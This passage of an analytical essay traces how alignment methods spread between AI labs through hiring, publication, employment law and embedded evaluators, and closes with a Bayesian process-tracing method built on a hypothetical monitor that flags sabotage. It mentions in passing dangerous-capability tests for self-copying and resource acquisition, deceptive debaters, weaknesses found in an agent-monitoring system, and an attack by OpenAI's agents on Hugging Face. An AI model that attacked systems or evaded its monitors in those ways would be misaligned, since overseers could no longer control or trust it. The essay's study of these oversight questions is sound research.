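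It is less clear that Barnes carried the tests out of OpenAI. She and 57 others wrote its 2021 paper on models that write code, which included some tests of whether the model behaved as its users intended. But much of her published research from OpenAI was about debate, and her team seems to have worked out its tests of autonomy after she had left. She more likely left with experience with frontier models and the trust of people who controlled access to them. Someone they didn't know might have found it much harder to get access to GPT-4 before its release.

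The labs might also have adopted something similar without her. In May 2023 researchers from DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several other organisations published *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, which argued that developers should test for dangerous capabilities before training or releasing a model. Christiano was one of them, so the paper is not fully independent of the nonprofit's work. But so many people favoured such tests by then that the labs would probably have introduced them within a year or two. METR's influence is easier to see in the form the tests took, especially the early emphasis on whether a model could copy itself and acquire resources.

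### Debate between AI systems

*AI safety via debate* (2018), by Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Amodei, proposed a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a human judge decides who wins. The judge may be unable to check a long argument, but each debater has a reason to point out the weakest step in its opponent's. If lies are harder to defend than the truth, both systems learn to win by telling the truth.

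Irving, Christiano and Amodei wrote "AI safety via debate" while all three were at OpenAI. By the end of 2021, Irving was at DeepMind, Christiano was running the Alignment Research Center and Amodei was running Anthropic. Each of these organisations therefore had someone who understood the idea thoroughly, whether or not its other staff had read the paper.

Irving joined DeepMind in October 2019. Ben Cottier, a researcher studying how language models spread, later asked him about Gopher, the large language model that DeepMind finished training in December 2020. Irving told him that people there had begun building bigger language models soon after he arrived, to use them in alignment schemes based on communication and recursion. Debate is one such scheme. The lab's first known paper devoted to debate, which Irving co-wrote, did not appear until November 2023, so an investigator who relied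 on papers would conclude that the idea had taken four years to reach the lab.

If Irving's account is right, ideas like debate influenced what DeepMind built years before the lab published anything about debate. Irving did not claim that he was the cause, and he said GPT-3 had also pushed DeepMind in this direction. He did not make clear whether he meant the published paper, the publicity that followed, or what people at the lab already knew of the model. Language models were improving quickly, and the lab would surely have built large ones eventually. But his account suggests that someone who brings an alignment idea to a lab risks also giving it a reason to make its models more capable.

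In 2024 Irving moved to the UK's AI Security Institute, where he and his colleagues published a sketch of how a developer could use debate to argue that a system is safe. DeepMind kept working on debate too, and in July 2024 a team there published a study, without Irving, of how well weak language models could judge debates between stronger ones. This looks like learning by hiring, since his former DeepMind colleagues were using his idea on their own. The evidence is not quite conclusive, because they must have started while he was still there or soon after he left, and they could all have learned the idea from the 2018 paper.

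Irving also kept working with former colleagues. In 2025 he published a new form of debate with Jonah Brown-Cohen of Google DeepMind and Georgios Piliouras, his two co-authors on the 2023 paper. They designed it to address a problem that Barnes had described on the AI Alignment Forum in December 2020. Her experiments at OpenAI had led her to think that a dishonest debater could build an argument so long that neither the judge nor the other debater could find the mistake. Knowledge of what failed usually stays with the people who ran the experiments, but Barnes published hers, so anyone could learn about the problem without hiring her.

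### Nine models like GPT-3

*Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Cottier's study for Rethink Priorities, shows how a method can spread between labs when its developers publish most of the details. Cottier examined GPT-3 and eight other language models developed up to 2022, using public documents and interviews or emails with about 30 experts. Seven of the nine models met his definition of a GPT-3-like model, which required at least 10²³ arithmetic operations of training. The other two were weaker but useful for comparison.

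DeepMind produced Gopher, a better model than GPT-3, seven months after OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper in May 2020. The first successful copy of GPT-3 itself came about two years after the paper, when Meta released OPT-175B in May 2022.

| Cottier's estimates | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Computing cost of the final training run | $12 million | $1.7 million |
| Total computing cost, including trial runs | $49 million | $6 million |
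| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

These costs are rough estimates. For GPT-3, he was 90% confident that the total was between $15 million and $130 million. Costs fell partly because chips improved, and he says newly published insights and free software also made the job easier.

Computing power was the biggest obstacle for most developers, followed by expertise. In an average project, computing cost about 16 times as much as salaries. Experience still matters because it can substitute for spending. Cottier estimated that someone with $2 million for computing could have copied GPT-3 with the staff and hardware of the top three to seven labs. With $10 million, about four people would have been enough, if they had two years of combined experience with models of at least a billion parameters. By these estimates, the leading labs' staff and equipment together were worth about $8 million of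 computing on a single project.

The value of published information depended on who was reading it. Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and chips, but in Cottier's view they did not know that models like GPT-3 were so useful or that making them bigger would improve them so predictably. They could learn this from OpenAI's papers without hiring anyone. Less experienced groups needed more help. EleutherAI, a volunteer research collective, copied OpenAI's published training settings instead of searching for its own, which saved it about a month. Cottier estimated that the lack of public training code delayed EleutherAI by two months but Meta by only two weeks. Both figures are guesses with wide margins, but the difference is what one would expect from Cohen and Levinthal's argument about absorptive capacity.

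Cottier also guessed that GPT-3 had sped up similar work at Google and DeepMind by about six months. He couldn't tell whether the speedup came from the paper, the publicity around it or inside knowledge. Inside knowledge is a real possibility, since Irving had moved from OpenAI to DeepMind a few months before the paper appeared. Finding out would probably require internal records from DeepMind.

The study would also tend to miss knowledge that people carried with them. Cottier concentrated on four ways a model can spread: open publication, replication, incremental research and independent discovery. He left out leaks by staff because they did not seem to have mattered so far. Legal moves to a new company aren't on the list either, so he would have had to count any resulting model as replication or incremental research.

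There is a good example that he seems to have overlooked. By a common rule of thumb, the computing needed to train a language model is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × words or parts of words in the training text

The largest model that Askell and colleagues used had 52 billion parameters and trained on 400 billion words or parts of words. That works out to about 1.25 × 10²³ operations for training, just above Cottier's threshold and about 40% of the total for GPT-3. Cottier's survey does not include the model, although the team that built it included eight people who had co-written the GPT-3 paper. The team built it within a year of starting a new company.

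Since Cottier finished the study in December 2022, far better models than GPT-3 have become available for anyone to download, so nobody needs to copy it any more. The leading labs have also become more secretive, as he predicted with 70% confidence. The developers of all nine models had published their architecture and training settings, but when OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it left the model's size, training data and training method out of the technical report. Some companies that release their models for download, such as DeepSeek, still publish detailed reports. But a lab that wants to know how a rival trained its best model can learn less from papers than Google could in 2020, so hiring someone who knows is probably more valuable than it was then.

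His conclusions are also less certain than the numbers make them look. He warned that he was generalising from a few cases in one narrow area and that many of his estimates could be wrong by a factor of ten. Copying a known model also differs from adopting an alignment method, because everyone could see that GPT-3 worked, whereas a lab may need someone to persuade it that a safety method is worth trying.

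### Founding teams

A single recruit joins a company that already has its own code, managers and habits. Cohen and Levinthal thought newcomers took time to become useful largely because they had to learn such things. Founders, by contrast, can set up a company the way they already know. If Ines joined a large lab, she would have to fit her monitor into training software somebody else had written and persuade a manager to pay for the computing, whereas if she and her whole team started a company, they could write the software around the monitor.

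A team can also move knowledge that none of its members has alone. Palomeras and Melero found that inventors at IBM were less likely to leave if their knowledge depended heavily on their colleagues' knowledge. That dependence is much less of an obstacle if the colleagues leave too. Training an assistant on human preferences requires a large language model, an interface for collecting comparisons, and people who can run reinforcement learning without the model becoming unstable. A rival that hired only Tom Brown would have gained an expert on training large models, but it would still have needed the interface and the reinforcement learning expertise. Anthropic's founders covered most of these areas between them, and they already knew whom to ask about what.

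The researchers who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic still had to teach newcomers. Askell and colleagues name six core research contributors, and only two of them, Amanda Askell and Ben Mann, had worked on the GPT-3 paper. Yuntao Bai, who had not, ran the experiments on training preference models and was the first author of the larger study four months later. A recruit to an established lab may have to teach hundreds of people who are busy with other methods. But people who knew OpenAI's methods made up a large share of Anthropic's early staff, including most of its leaders, so newcomers could hardly avoid learning from them.

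When researchers change labs, their influence soon becomes impossible to separate from everyone else's. *Constitutional AI* (2022), a paper drafted by Bai and Jared Kaplan, introduced a method in which an AI model uses a written list of principles to do much of the judging that crowdworkers had done. Its contribution statement credits Kaplan with the main ideas, which he developed in discussion with Bai, Askell and Saurav Kadavath. It also names 11 people whose conversations helped shape the work. At least four of them, Askell, Amodei, McCandlish and Olah, had done research at OpenAI. Some of what they contributed must have come from their years there, though they probably couldn't say which parts.

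Founders also have to find their own funding. If computing power was the main obstacle to building a model like GPT-3, as Cottier found, Anthropic's knowledge would have been little use without the $124 million it raised in 2021. Investors could not inspect what the team knew, for the reason Arrow gave, but they could see that its members had built GPT-3, and this record helped the founders get the computing power they needed to use their knowledge.

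The founding of Anthropic also calls for a different counterfactual than a single hire does. When a lab hires one researcher, we can ask how long it would have taken to get the same method without her. Anthropic would not have existed without its founders, so the useful comparison is with what they would have done if they had stayed at OpenAI. Staying may have made little difference at first to training on human preferences, since OpenAI published InstructGPT at about the same time without them. Olah would presumably have continued his work on circuits at OpenAI, where some of his co-authors stayed and kept studying the insides of models. The larger effect of the founding was to create a second lab that could use all of these methods on its own frontier models and compete with OpenAI.

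## What employers and courts let a researcher carry

Anthropic's founders started a rival to OpenAI within months of leaving it. In many places, OpenAI could have made them wait with a non-compete agreement, in which an employee promises not to join or start a competitor for some time after leaving. California courts won't enforce such an agreement against an ordinary employee, but they do enforce trade secret law, so a researcher who can join a rival immediately may still be barred from using or sharing some of what she knows.

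### Skill, confidential information and trade secrets

The English case *Faccenda Chicken v Fowler* (1986) shows roughly what knowledge an employee can use after leaving a company. A sales manager left a company that sold fresh chickens from refrigerated vans and set up a similar business in the same area. The company complained that he was using what he knew about its customers, routes and prices, but the Court of Appeal allowed it. An employee has to keep such information confidential while he works for the company, but once he leaves, what he remembers is largely his own experience. Without a further contract, he then has to keep only trade secrets and equally sensitive information confidential.

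American law defines a trade secret as information that is valuable because competitors don't know it and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. Employers usually add a confidentiality agreement that covers much more, but courts limit these agreements too. In *Brown v. TGS Management* (2020), a California court refused to enforce confidentiality terms so broad that they would have kept a securities trader out of his profession.

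Suppose Ines leaves the lab for a competitor after a few years. The table shows roughly what she could use there.

| What Ines knows | Likely status | May she use it? |
|---|---|---|
| How to tell early that a training run is failing | General skill | Yes |
| The recipe in her old nonprofit's paper | Public | Yes |
| Which of the lab's engineers are good at this work | Confidential while she works there | Usually, unless her contract forbids it |
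| Which versions of the monitor the lab tried without success | Possibly a trade secret | Doubtful |
| The lab's training code and staged logs | Trade secret | No |

In the United States, even knowledge of what failed can be a trade secret. The rule is hard to apply because nobody can make a researcher who changes jobs run an experiment she knows will fail.

In practice, the restrictions mostly affect people who leave labs, since a safety nonprofit rarely has a reason to claim trade secrets.

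### Non-competes in California and the UK

Section 16600 of California's business code voids contracts that restrain anyone from practising a lawful profession, trade or business, a rule that came about largely by historical accident, according to the San Francisco Fed. One exception covers people who sell a business, so a researcher who sells her start-up to a lab may have to accept a binding non-compete. Since 2024 the ban has also applied to agreements that employees signed in other states. Some American courts have blocked a move on the ground that the employee could not do the new job without using the old employer's secrets, but California courts reject that argument.

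English courts will enforce a non-compete if it protects a legitimate interest, such as trade secrets, and goes no further than is reasonable. UK employers can also put someone on garden leave during her notice period, when she is still paid but must stay away from the office and can't work for anyone else.

In April 2025 Business Insider reported, citing former employees, that London-based Google DeepMind had used non-competes to keep some UK staff from joining competitors for six months or a year while still paying them. Google said it used them selectively and that its contracts were in line with the market.

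A delay like this can mislead an investigator who dates moves from job profiles. A researcher on a year's garden leave may still list DeepMind as her employer, although she stopped seeing its internal work when the leave began. When she starts at a rival, her knowledge of DeepMind's methods is a year old, while her general skill has lasted much better. Long non-competes therefore probably delay researchers and also mean that they bring general skill more than current knowledge of their old lab.

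### The Michigan experiment

Places that enforce non-competes differ in many other ways from places that don't, so we can't learn much about the law's effect by comparing how often people change jobs in each. Michigan is a better test because its law changed apparently by mistake. The state had banned non-competes since 1905, but in 1985 the legislature repealed the ban when it replaced the state's antitrust law. Since nobody had intended the change, employers and inventors had no reason to prepare for it.

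*Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (Marx, Strumsky and Fleming, 2009) used patent records to follow inventors who had worked in Michigan before the repeal. It compared them with inventors in states that still refused to enforce non-competes, using a difference-in-differences method and adjusting for changes in the car industry, which dominated Michigan's economy. Michigan inventors' rate of changing employers fell by about 8% relative to the comparison group. It fell more sharply for inventors with firm-specific skills and for those who specialised in a narrow technical field.

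Specialists probably suffer most because almost every employer who wants them is a competitor, and many alignment researchers are in that position. However, the estimate covers only people with patents, and adjusting for the car industry may not remove all the effects of the industry's troubles in the 1980s.

The repeal also changed where people went. *Regional Technological Dynamism and Noncompete Clauses* (2016) found that technical workers in Michigan became more likely to switch industry, and that those who switched earned less, which suggests their old skills were less useful in the new job. Michigan also lost inventors to states that don't enforce non-competes, especially inventors whose work was collaborative and influential. A count of job moves would miss part of the harm to knowledge flows, because an engineer who leaves her field to comply with a non-compete still counts as a mover.

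### Gilson's argument about Silicon Valley

AnnaLee Saxenian documented the high staff turnover at Silicon Valley's electronics firms and argued in the 1990s that it had helped the region overtake Route 128, the technology district outside Boston. She attributed the turnover to culture. Gilson (1999), in *The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial Districts*, proposed that this culture grew out of differences in state law. Massachusetts enforced non-competes, and by the time one expires, after a year or two, much of what an engineer knows has lost its commercial value. A California firm could only sue over trade secrets, which is slow and expensive and works badly for tacit knowledge. Each firm would have preferred to keep its own people, but since none could, they all gained from the knowledge that new hires brought from other firms.

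The main reply is that differences in non-compete law can't account for the two regions' fortunes. Barnett and Sichelman (2020) argue this in *The Case for Noncompetes*, and add that such agreements may encourage firms to invest in research and training. The Boston firms had also specialised in minicomputers, which lost their market to personal computers.

Evidence on job changes partly supports each side. Cato Institute's *Should Noncompetes Be Enforced* reports that a man in California's computer industry was 56% more likely to change jobs in a given month than the average Californian. This comparison can't show the ban's effect, because the ban covers both of them. Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer (2006) made a more useful comparison and found that computer workers changed jobs more often in Silicon Valley than in computer clusters outside California, and about as often in California's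 other computer clusters as in Silicon Valley, as Gilson would predict. Outside the computer industry, though, Californians changed jobs no more often than other Americans.

The ban probably makes frequent moves possible but is not enough to cause them. Michigan's 8% also suggests that changing the law has a fairly modest effect on its own, at least in the short run. Even so, Balan (2021), who worked at the Federal Trade Commission, concluded that the benefits of non-competes are probably too small for a ban to do major economic damage.

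### Silence and publication at frontier labs

Non-competes are mostly unenforceable in California, so labs there rely on confidentiality agreements. Some have also restricted what former staff can say about them. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. After the report, OpenAI dropped the non-disparagement term from its standard exit papers and released most former employees from it. Two months later Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had contained such terms too, and said the company was removing them.

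The former employees who benefited from these changes still owe their old labs confidentiality. For example, they may now say that a lab neglected safety, but they may not describe the unpublished experiment that convinced them.

Labs also control what current staff publish. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had made its internal review of papers much stricter, according to seven current and former research scientists. The company had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues before they could publish. DeepMind said that its policies preserved its teams' ability to publish. An investigator who dated a lab's first use of an idea from an embargoed paper would be at least six months late. Reviews like this may also partly explain why researchers publish less after they join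 companies.

### xAI's lawsuits

Two lawsuits by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, show that a court case may reveal little about whether knowledge moved. In August 2025 xAI sued Xuechen Li, an engineer who had resigned after accepting a job at OpenAI. It alleged that he had copied confidential files about Grok, its chatbot, and had admitted doing so at a meeting. Judge Rita Lin soon issued a temporary order that kept Li from working on generative AI for OpenAI or any other competitor until xAI confirmed that he no longer had its files. The order did not decide whether xAI's allegations were true, but while it lasted it restricted Li much as a non-compete agreement would, even though California bans such agreements.

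In September 2025 xAI also sued OpenAI, claiming that former xAI employees had taken source code and other secrets to their new jobs. Lin dismissed the case in February 2026 but let xAI try again. Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses xAI Trade-Secrets Suit Against Rival OpenAI for Now* (2026) explains that xAI had not alleged any facts showing that OpenAI had encouraged theft, or that the employees had used stolen secrets at OpenAI. In Lin's view, the complaint merely pointed to eight people who had left for OpenAI at around the same time.

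The second version focused on a presentation Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Suffers Second Court Blow In A Month* describes xAI's claim that OpenAI was behind in reinforcement learning and wanted what Li knew about the July 2025 release of Grok 4. Lin dismissed this version in June 2026 and did not allow another. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff*, she held that asking a recruit about past work does not amount to encouraging the theft of secrets. OpenAI denied obtaining any of xAI's secrets and said Li never worked at OpenAI.

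At this stage of a case, a judge takes the alleged facts as true and asks whether they would break the law. Nobody had to produce evidence of what Li said or what OpenAI did afterwards, so the ruling doesn't show that no knowledge moved. Lin also had to judge OpenAI's conduct, which is irrelevant to an attribution study. If a candidate accidentally reveals a secret in an interview and the engineers use it without realising it is secret, their company may have done nothing unlawful, but the knowledge has still moved. A career record would not show this transfer if the candidate never took the job.

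If the case had continued, xAI would have had to prove that OpenAI used its secrets. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* calls this one of the hardest questions in such cases, because a finished model reveals very little about how its developers trained it. The best evidence would probably be a distinguishing detail in the rival's code, such as Ines's 1,700-word pieces. A court can order a company to hand over code that no outside researcher would see.

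### Evaluators inside the labs

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Both feared that the evaluators would carry proprietary information to rivals, according to *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express. One proposal was to have lab employees watch the evaluators at work. Another was to bar evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time.

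CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access that Anthropic has set up. METR is in the most open tier, and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the most restricted. Faculty, an AI company owned by the consultancy Accenture, is also an evaluator there. OpenAI chose METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares four of the arrangements.

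| Evaluator and lab | Access | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff, with about the access of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Its findings, without a veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can question publicly |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report | What Anthropic approves |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months | Two reports, from which OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information |
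| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with OpenAI's alignment tests | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

At OpenAI, METR is examining the company's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire, an interpretability company, works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

METR therefore has people at both companies and could pass information between them. Anthropic withholds its models' architecture from evaluators because they may also work for other companies, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. METR's embedded team also can't share its work with METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. OpenAI's protocols, set out in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, include conflict disclosures and cool-off periods.

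Such rules can protect files and particular findings, but not what evaluators learn about doing their job. METR (2026) reports that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and found several new weaknesses. The two testers will presumably look for similar weaknesses in the next monitor they test, whoever built it.

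Apollo's terms would also limit a study of influence. Mowshowitz quotes a rule that Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversations with OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may say when OpenAI has refused. If an engineer mentioned that a recruit had brought a method from a rival, OpenAI would have little reason to confirm it.

### How secrecy biases the evidence

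Secrecy removes citations, and the threat of a lawsuit discourages researchers from supplying the missing information themselves. An investigator who asks a researcher what she brought from her last lab is asking her for evidence against herself and her new employer. The safe answer is that she brought only general skill, and she has good reason to give it whether or not it is true. Collins could learn who had taught whom to build a laser by asking the builders, because most of them had little to lose by telling him.

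A cautious researcher who changes jobs may also remove evidence from the code. If Ines worried that a rival lab's lawyers might read her code, she could cut the logs into 2,000-word pieces instead of 1,700. The monitor would work just as well, but the code would no longer contain the best clue to where she learned the method.

There is some evidence of this caution among people who deal with evaluators. OpenAI fired three employees in October 2026 for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were really fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni says in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report, that former colleagues feared their personal phones would be searched for messages to third parties. OpenAI disputed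 his account, and a dismissed employee is not a neutral witness, but colleagues who believed him would probably be careful about what they told any outsider.

Evaluators also have reasons to be careful about what they publish. METR (2026) disclosed that it had assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. After investigating the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, METR and Redwood stood by their findings. But they acknowledged that they had worried about deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after future incidents, and that this worry had influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

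Interviews probably miss more of the transfers between labs than of those from nonprofits to labs. Someone who moves from a nonprofit to a lab can usually talk about the method she brought, and her old employer will be glad of the credit. Someone who moves between two labs risks much more by talking. Suppose a lab gets ten methods through recruits from nonprofits and ten through recruits from rivals. If eight of the first group and two of the second will talk, an investigator who relies on interviews will find half the transfers and conclude that 80% of them came from nonprofits, when the true share is 50%. These numbers are made up, but an error in this direction would make the funders of nonprofits look more effective than they are.

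Court records can recover some of what interviews miss, because witnesses have to answer under oath. But they cover only moves that led an employer to sue, and many cases end before anyone testifies. While interviews understate what researchers take with them, companies overstate it in their complaints, because they have an incentive to describe a former engineer's ordinary skill as a company secret.

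## How an attribution study can count the movement of people

Papers, career records, interviews and court files all miss some of the methods that researchers carry between employers, but not all the same ones, so an investigator who wants to know whether one method reached a lab through one person should combine them. Political scientists call this kind of work process tracing. They gather evidence about a single case and ask which of several explanations fits it best. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) discusses a study of why the United States has not used nuclear weapons since the Second World War. As with a hire, researchers can't rerun the events to test their explanations.

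### Defining the method and dating its first use

The investigator starts by writing down exactly what may have moved. For Ines's imaginary monitor, "monitoring AI models" is too broad, because a lab might have been doing some of that for years. A better definition is a small model, trained on a mix of real and staged logs, that reads a larger model's log and flags sabotage. The definition should leave out the 1,700-word pieces. If it included them, a monitor that the lab developed independently would almost never count as the same method, and the investigator would have assumed the answer.

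The definition also affects who counts as the inventor. Alex Turner's team, for example, can claim to have invented activation steering only if the definition excludes vectors found by optimisation. The investigator should choose the definition before looking at what the lab built, because afterwards they may be tempted to pick the one that makes the best story.

Collier suggests beginning with a timeline. It should include the lab's first experiment, first internal document and first publication on the method. It should also include when each person who might have brought the method first had contact with the lab and when they started work there. First contact matters because a candidate may explain her method in a job interview months before she starts, and Roger Grosse was writing papers with Anthropic's researchers while he was still a professor in Toronto. Many of these dates will be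 uncertain, so the investigator should record them as ranges.

A lab normally uses a method before publishing anything about it, so the publication date gives only the latest possible date of first use. If Ines joined after the lab published its monitor, her hiring did not bring the monitor there. If she joined a month before publication, the lab was probably already working on it when she arrived, but only internal records could confirm this.

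### Possible carriers and rival routes

Next, the investigator lists everyone who knew the method and had some contact with the lab, including interns, fellows, part-time advisers, outside evaluators and co-authors as well as permanent staff. The best-known person on the list may not be the one who brought the method to the lab. For example, a former intern who had helped Ines stage the logs may have joined the lab four months before she did.

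The method could also have reached the lab without anyone taking a job there. The lab's engineers might have read the paper, run the nonprofit's public code, heard a talk, phoned someone, or invented the monitor themselves. In *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, Fairfield and Charman (2017) argue that an investigator should compare an explanation with specific rivals, not just with the claim that it is false. In their example, police find a suspect's glove at a murder scene. The glove is strong evidence against its owner if the only other suspect is a stranger, but much weaker if the other suspect is the owner's bitter ex-spouse, who could have planted it. Similarly, the 1,700-word pieces would be very surprising if the lab had invented the monitor alone, but not if one of its engineers had discussed it with Ines's colleagues.

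More than one route may have mattered, since the lab could easily have both read the paper and hired Ines. Collier accepts in a 2019 addendum to his article that rival explanations need not exclude each other. Fairfield and Charman deal with this by grading the possibilities, which here might be "mostly the paper", "both about equally" and "mostly Ines". Only one of these can be true, so an investigator can give them probabilities that add up to 1, though people may disagree about where "mostly" begins.

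### Looking for matching details

Misspelled labels and settings that no longer do anything are good distinguishing details, as are arbitrary numbers like the 1,700 words. The investigator also has to check that the detail isn't public. Anthropic's use of the raw preference score as a reward, for example, could have come from OpenAI's published work or from a person.

Someone who compares enough details will find a match by chance. If an investigator checks 200 settings and each has a 1% chance of matching, two will match on average even if no idea passed from the nonprofit to the lab. People at the nonprofit should write a short list of details to compare before anyone looks at the lab's code, and the investigator should report the mismatches as well as the matches.

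The list could also contain decoys. For example, it could mix two real details with ten invented ones that look just as plausible, and an engineer at the lab could mark those that match the lab's monitor. If several decoys match, accidental matches are common, and a match on a real detail is weak evidence. The engineer would reveal nothing else about the code, so a lab might agree to this even if it would never let an outsider read the code.

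### Comparison teams and interviews

Even a perfect match does not show what the lab would have done without Ines. To estimate that, the investigator can compare the lab with similar teams that did not hire anyone from the nonprofit, much as economists compared recruits' patents with matched patents by inventors who did not move. The investigator should choose teams that wanted a monitor, had enough staff and computing power to build one, and could read the same paper.

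There will rarely be many such teams. If one of three built a monitor within a year, the best guess is that a lab with only the paper would succeed about a third of the time, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 80%. The comparison is still useful if it reveals something the investigator overlooked, such as a team that had a working monitor before the paper came out.

The investigator should interview people at the nonprofit and the lab separately, before either side has heard the other's account. Collins objected to questionnaires that ask scientists to name their influences, so the questions should be about particular decisions. "Who suggested adding the staged logs late?" is easier to answer than "How much did Ines influence you?", and the answer may lead to a dated email.

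Fairfield and Charman recommend that investigators treat the evidence from an interview as "this person said X" rather than as X, and then ask how likely the person would be to say X under each explanation. Suppose a researcher who moved between two rival labs insists that she brought only general skill. If she would say this 95% of the time when it was true and 90% of the time when it was false, her statement is very weak evidence. The same denial deserves more weight when it comes from someone who would gain by claiming credit.

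Two witnesses who agree may have the same source. An engineer who says that Ines introduced the monitor may have seen her do it, or may have read about it in the company newsletter. Asking him how he knows is usually enough to find out.

### Four tests of evidence

The political scientist Stephen Van Evera distinguished four ways a piece of evidence can test an explanation. Collier classifies these tests by whether an explanation must pass to survive and whether passing is enough to establish it. The table applies the tests to the claim that Ines brought the monitor to the lab by taking a job there.

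| Test | If the claim passes | If it fails | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | Slightly more likely | Slightly less likely | The lab's interest in monitors grew soon after she arrived |
| Hoop | Still possible | Ruled out | She joined before the lab first used the method |
| Smoking gun | Confirmed | Somewhat less likely | The lab's monitor uses 1,700-word pieces, a figure nobody published |
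| Doubly decisive | Confirmed, and its rivals ruled out | Ruled out | A complete record of the lab's code shows who wrote the first version and what they worked from |

An explanation that fails a hoop test is ruled out, however well everything else fits. If the lab was using the monitor in March and Ines joined in June, hiring her did not bring it there. The later moves of people who had worked on sparse autoencoders fail the same test. Ines might still have described her monitor to the lab's engineers in February, but the investigator would have to test that as a separate claim, about personal contact rather than hiring.

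Failing a hoop test rules a person out, but passing it proves little, since everyone the lab hired before March passes it. The 1,700-word pieces are a smoking gun, strong evidence that someone brought the method from the nonprofit, but their absence would not rule Ines out, since she might have changed the length.

In social science, a single test rarely confirms one explanation and rules out all the others, but several weaker tests together can. For example, hoop tests might eliminate the intern and the public code, leaving Ines as the only explanation for a detail that matches.

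The same evidence can also belong to different tests, depending on what the investigator already knows. Collier's example is the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", in which a racehorse's trainer is found dead with a surgical knife. The knife is a smoking gun that he meant to harm the horse if it is an extraordinary thing for a trainer to carry, but a straw in the wind if it is only a little odd. The length of the pieces would also become a straw in the wind if 1,700 words turned out to be the default in popular software.

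Missing evidence needs similar care. TASO's *Process tracing briefing*, a guide from a British centre for evidence on higher education, borrows the example of feeling for change in a pocket. If you find none, there is very probably none, because you would have felt it. The absence of Ines's name from the lab's public safety report is much weaker evidence, because such reports often don't mention who suggested what. Its absence from a full record of the project's discussions would be strong evidence.

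Fairfield and Charman would drop the four categories of test because evidence differs in strength by degree, not by type. They are right about how to weigh evidence, but the tests are still useful for planning a study. A quick hoop test, such as checking two dates, can save weeks of interviews.

### How much a matching detail should change the estimate

The investigator can weigh evidence by degree using Bayes' rule, a way to update a probability when new evidence arrives. All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that before examining the lab's code, the investigator thinks there is a 0.30 chance that Ines carried the method there. This starting probability, called the prior, is close to the share of transfers in Collins's laser study that involved a long stay, but lasers in 1971 are a very rough guide.

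The investigator then finds the 1,700-word pieces in the lab's monitor. If Ines carried the method, there was a 0.60 chance of finding them, since she or her colleagues might have changed the length. If she didn't, there was a 0.05 chance. The updated probability is:

chance that she carried it = (0.30 × 0.60) / (0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.05) = 0.18 / 0.215 ≈ 0.84

Now suppose that the nonprofit had released code containing the figure of 1,700. The lab could have copied it without meeting anybody, so the chance of finding the same pieces if Ines did not carry the method rises from 0.05 to 0.40:

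chance that she carried it = 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.70 × 0.40) = 0.18 / 0.46 ≈ 0.39

An afternoon of searching for public copies of the code could therefore be more useful than several interviews. If the lab's monitor did not use 1,700-word pieces, and nobody had published the figure, the probability would fall only from 0.30 to about 0.15.

The figure of 0.05 combines several rival routes. Suppose the investigator started with a 0.10 chance that the lab learned the method through a call or visit, and a 0.60 chance that it used the paper or invented the method itself. The 1,700-word pieces had a 0.20 chance of appearing after a call or visit, and a 0.025 chance of appearing by accident if the lab used the paper or invented the method. Weighted by the starting chances, these average to 0.05. After the match, the chance of a call or visit is about 0.09, compared with 0.07 for the paper or independent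 invention. So the investigator can be about 93% sure that somebody told the lab, and 84% sure that Ines did so by taking a job there.

A second matching detail adds less evidence than the first. Suppose the nonprofit's staged logs and the lab's contain the same misspelled label. If the investigator treats this as independent evidence, as strong as the first detail, the probability that Ines carried the method rises to 0.98. But anyone who shared the first detail, whether in a call or by joining the lab, would probably have shared the second as well. If the chance of that is 0.80 in both cases, the probability rises only to 0.90. Fairfield and Charman stress that an investigator should judge each new piece of evidence in light of the evidence already counted, and admit that this can be extremely hard with real cases.

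Fairfield and Charman also propose measuring the strength of evidence in decibels, like the loudness of sound. Each additional 10 decibels multiplies the ratio between the two probabilities by ten. In the first calculation the ratio is 0.60 to 0.05, or 12 to 1, which is about 11 decibels. With the public code it is 1.5 to 1, or less than 2 decibels. They suggest treating about 30 decibels, a ratio of 1,000 to 1, as decisive. By that standard, one matching detail is strong evidence but far from decisive, and calling it a smoking gun could make the investigator overconfident.

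### Dividing credit between a paper and a hire

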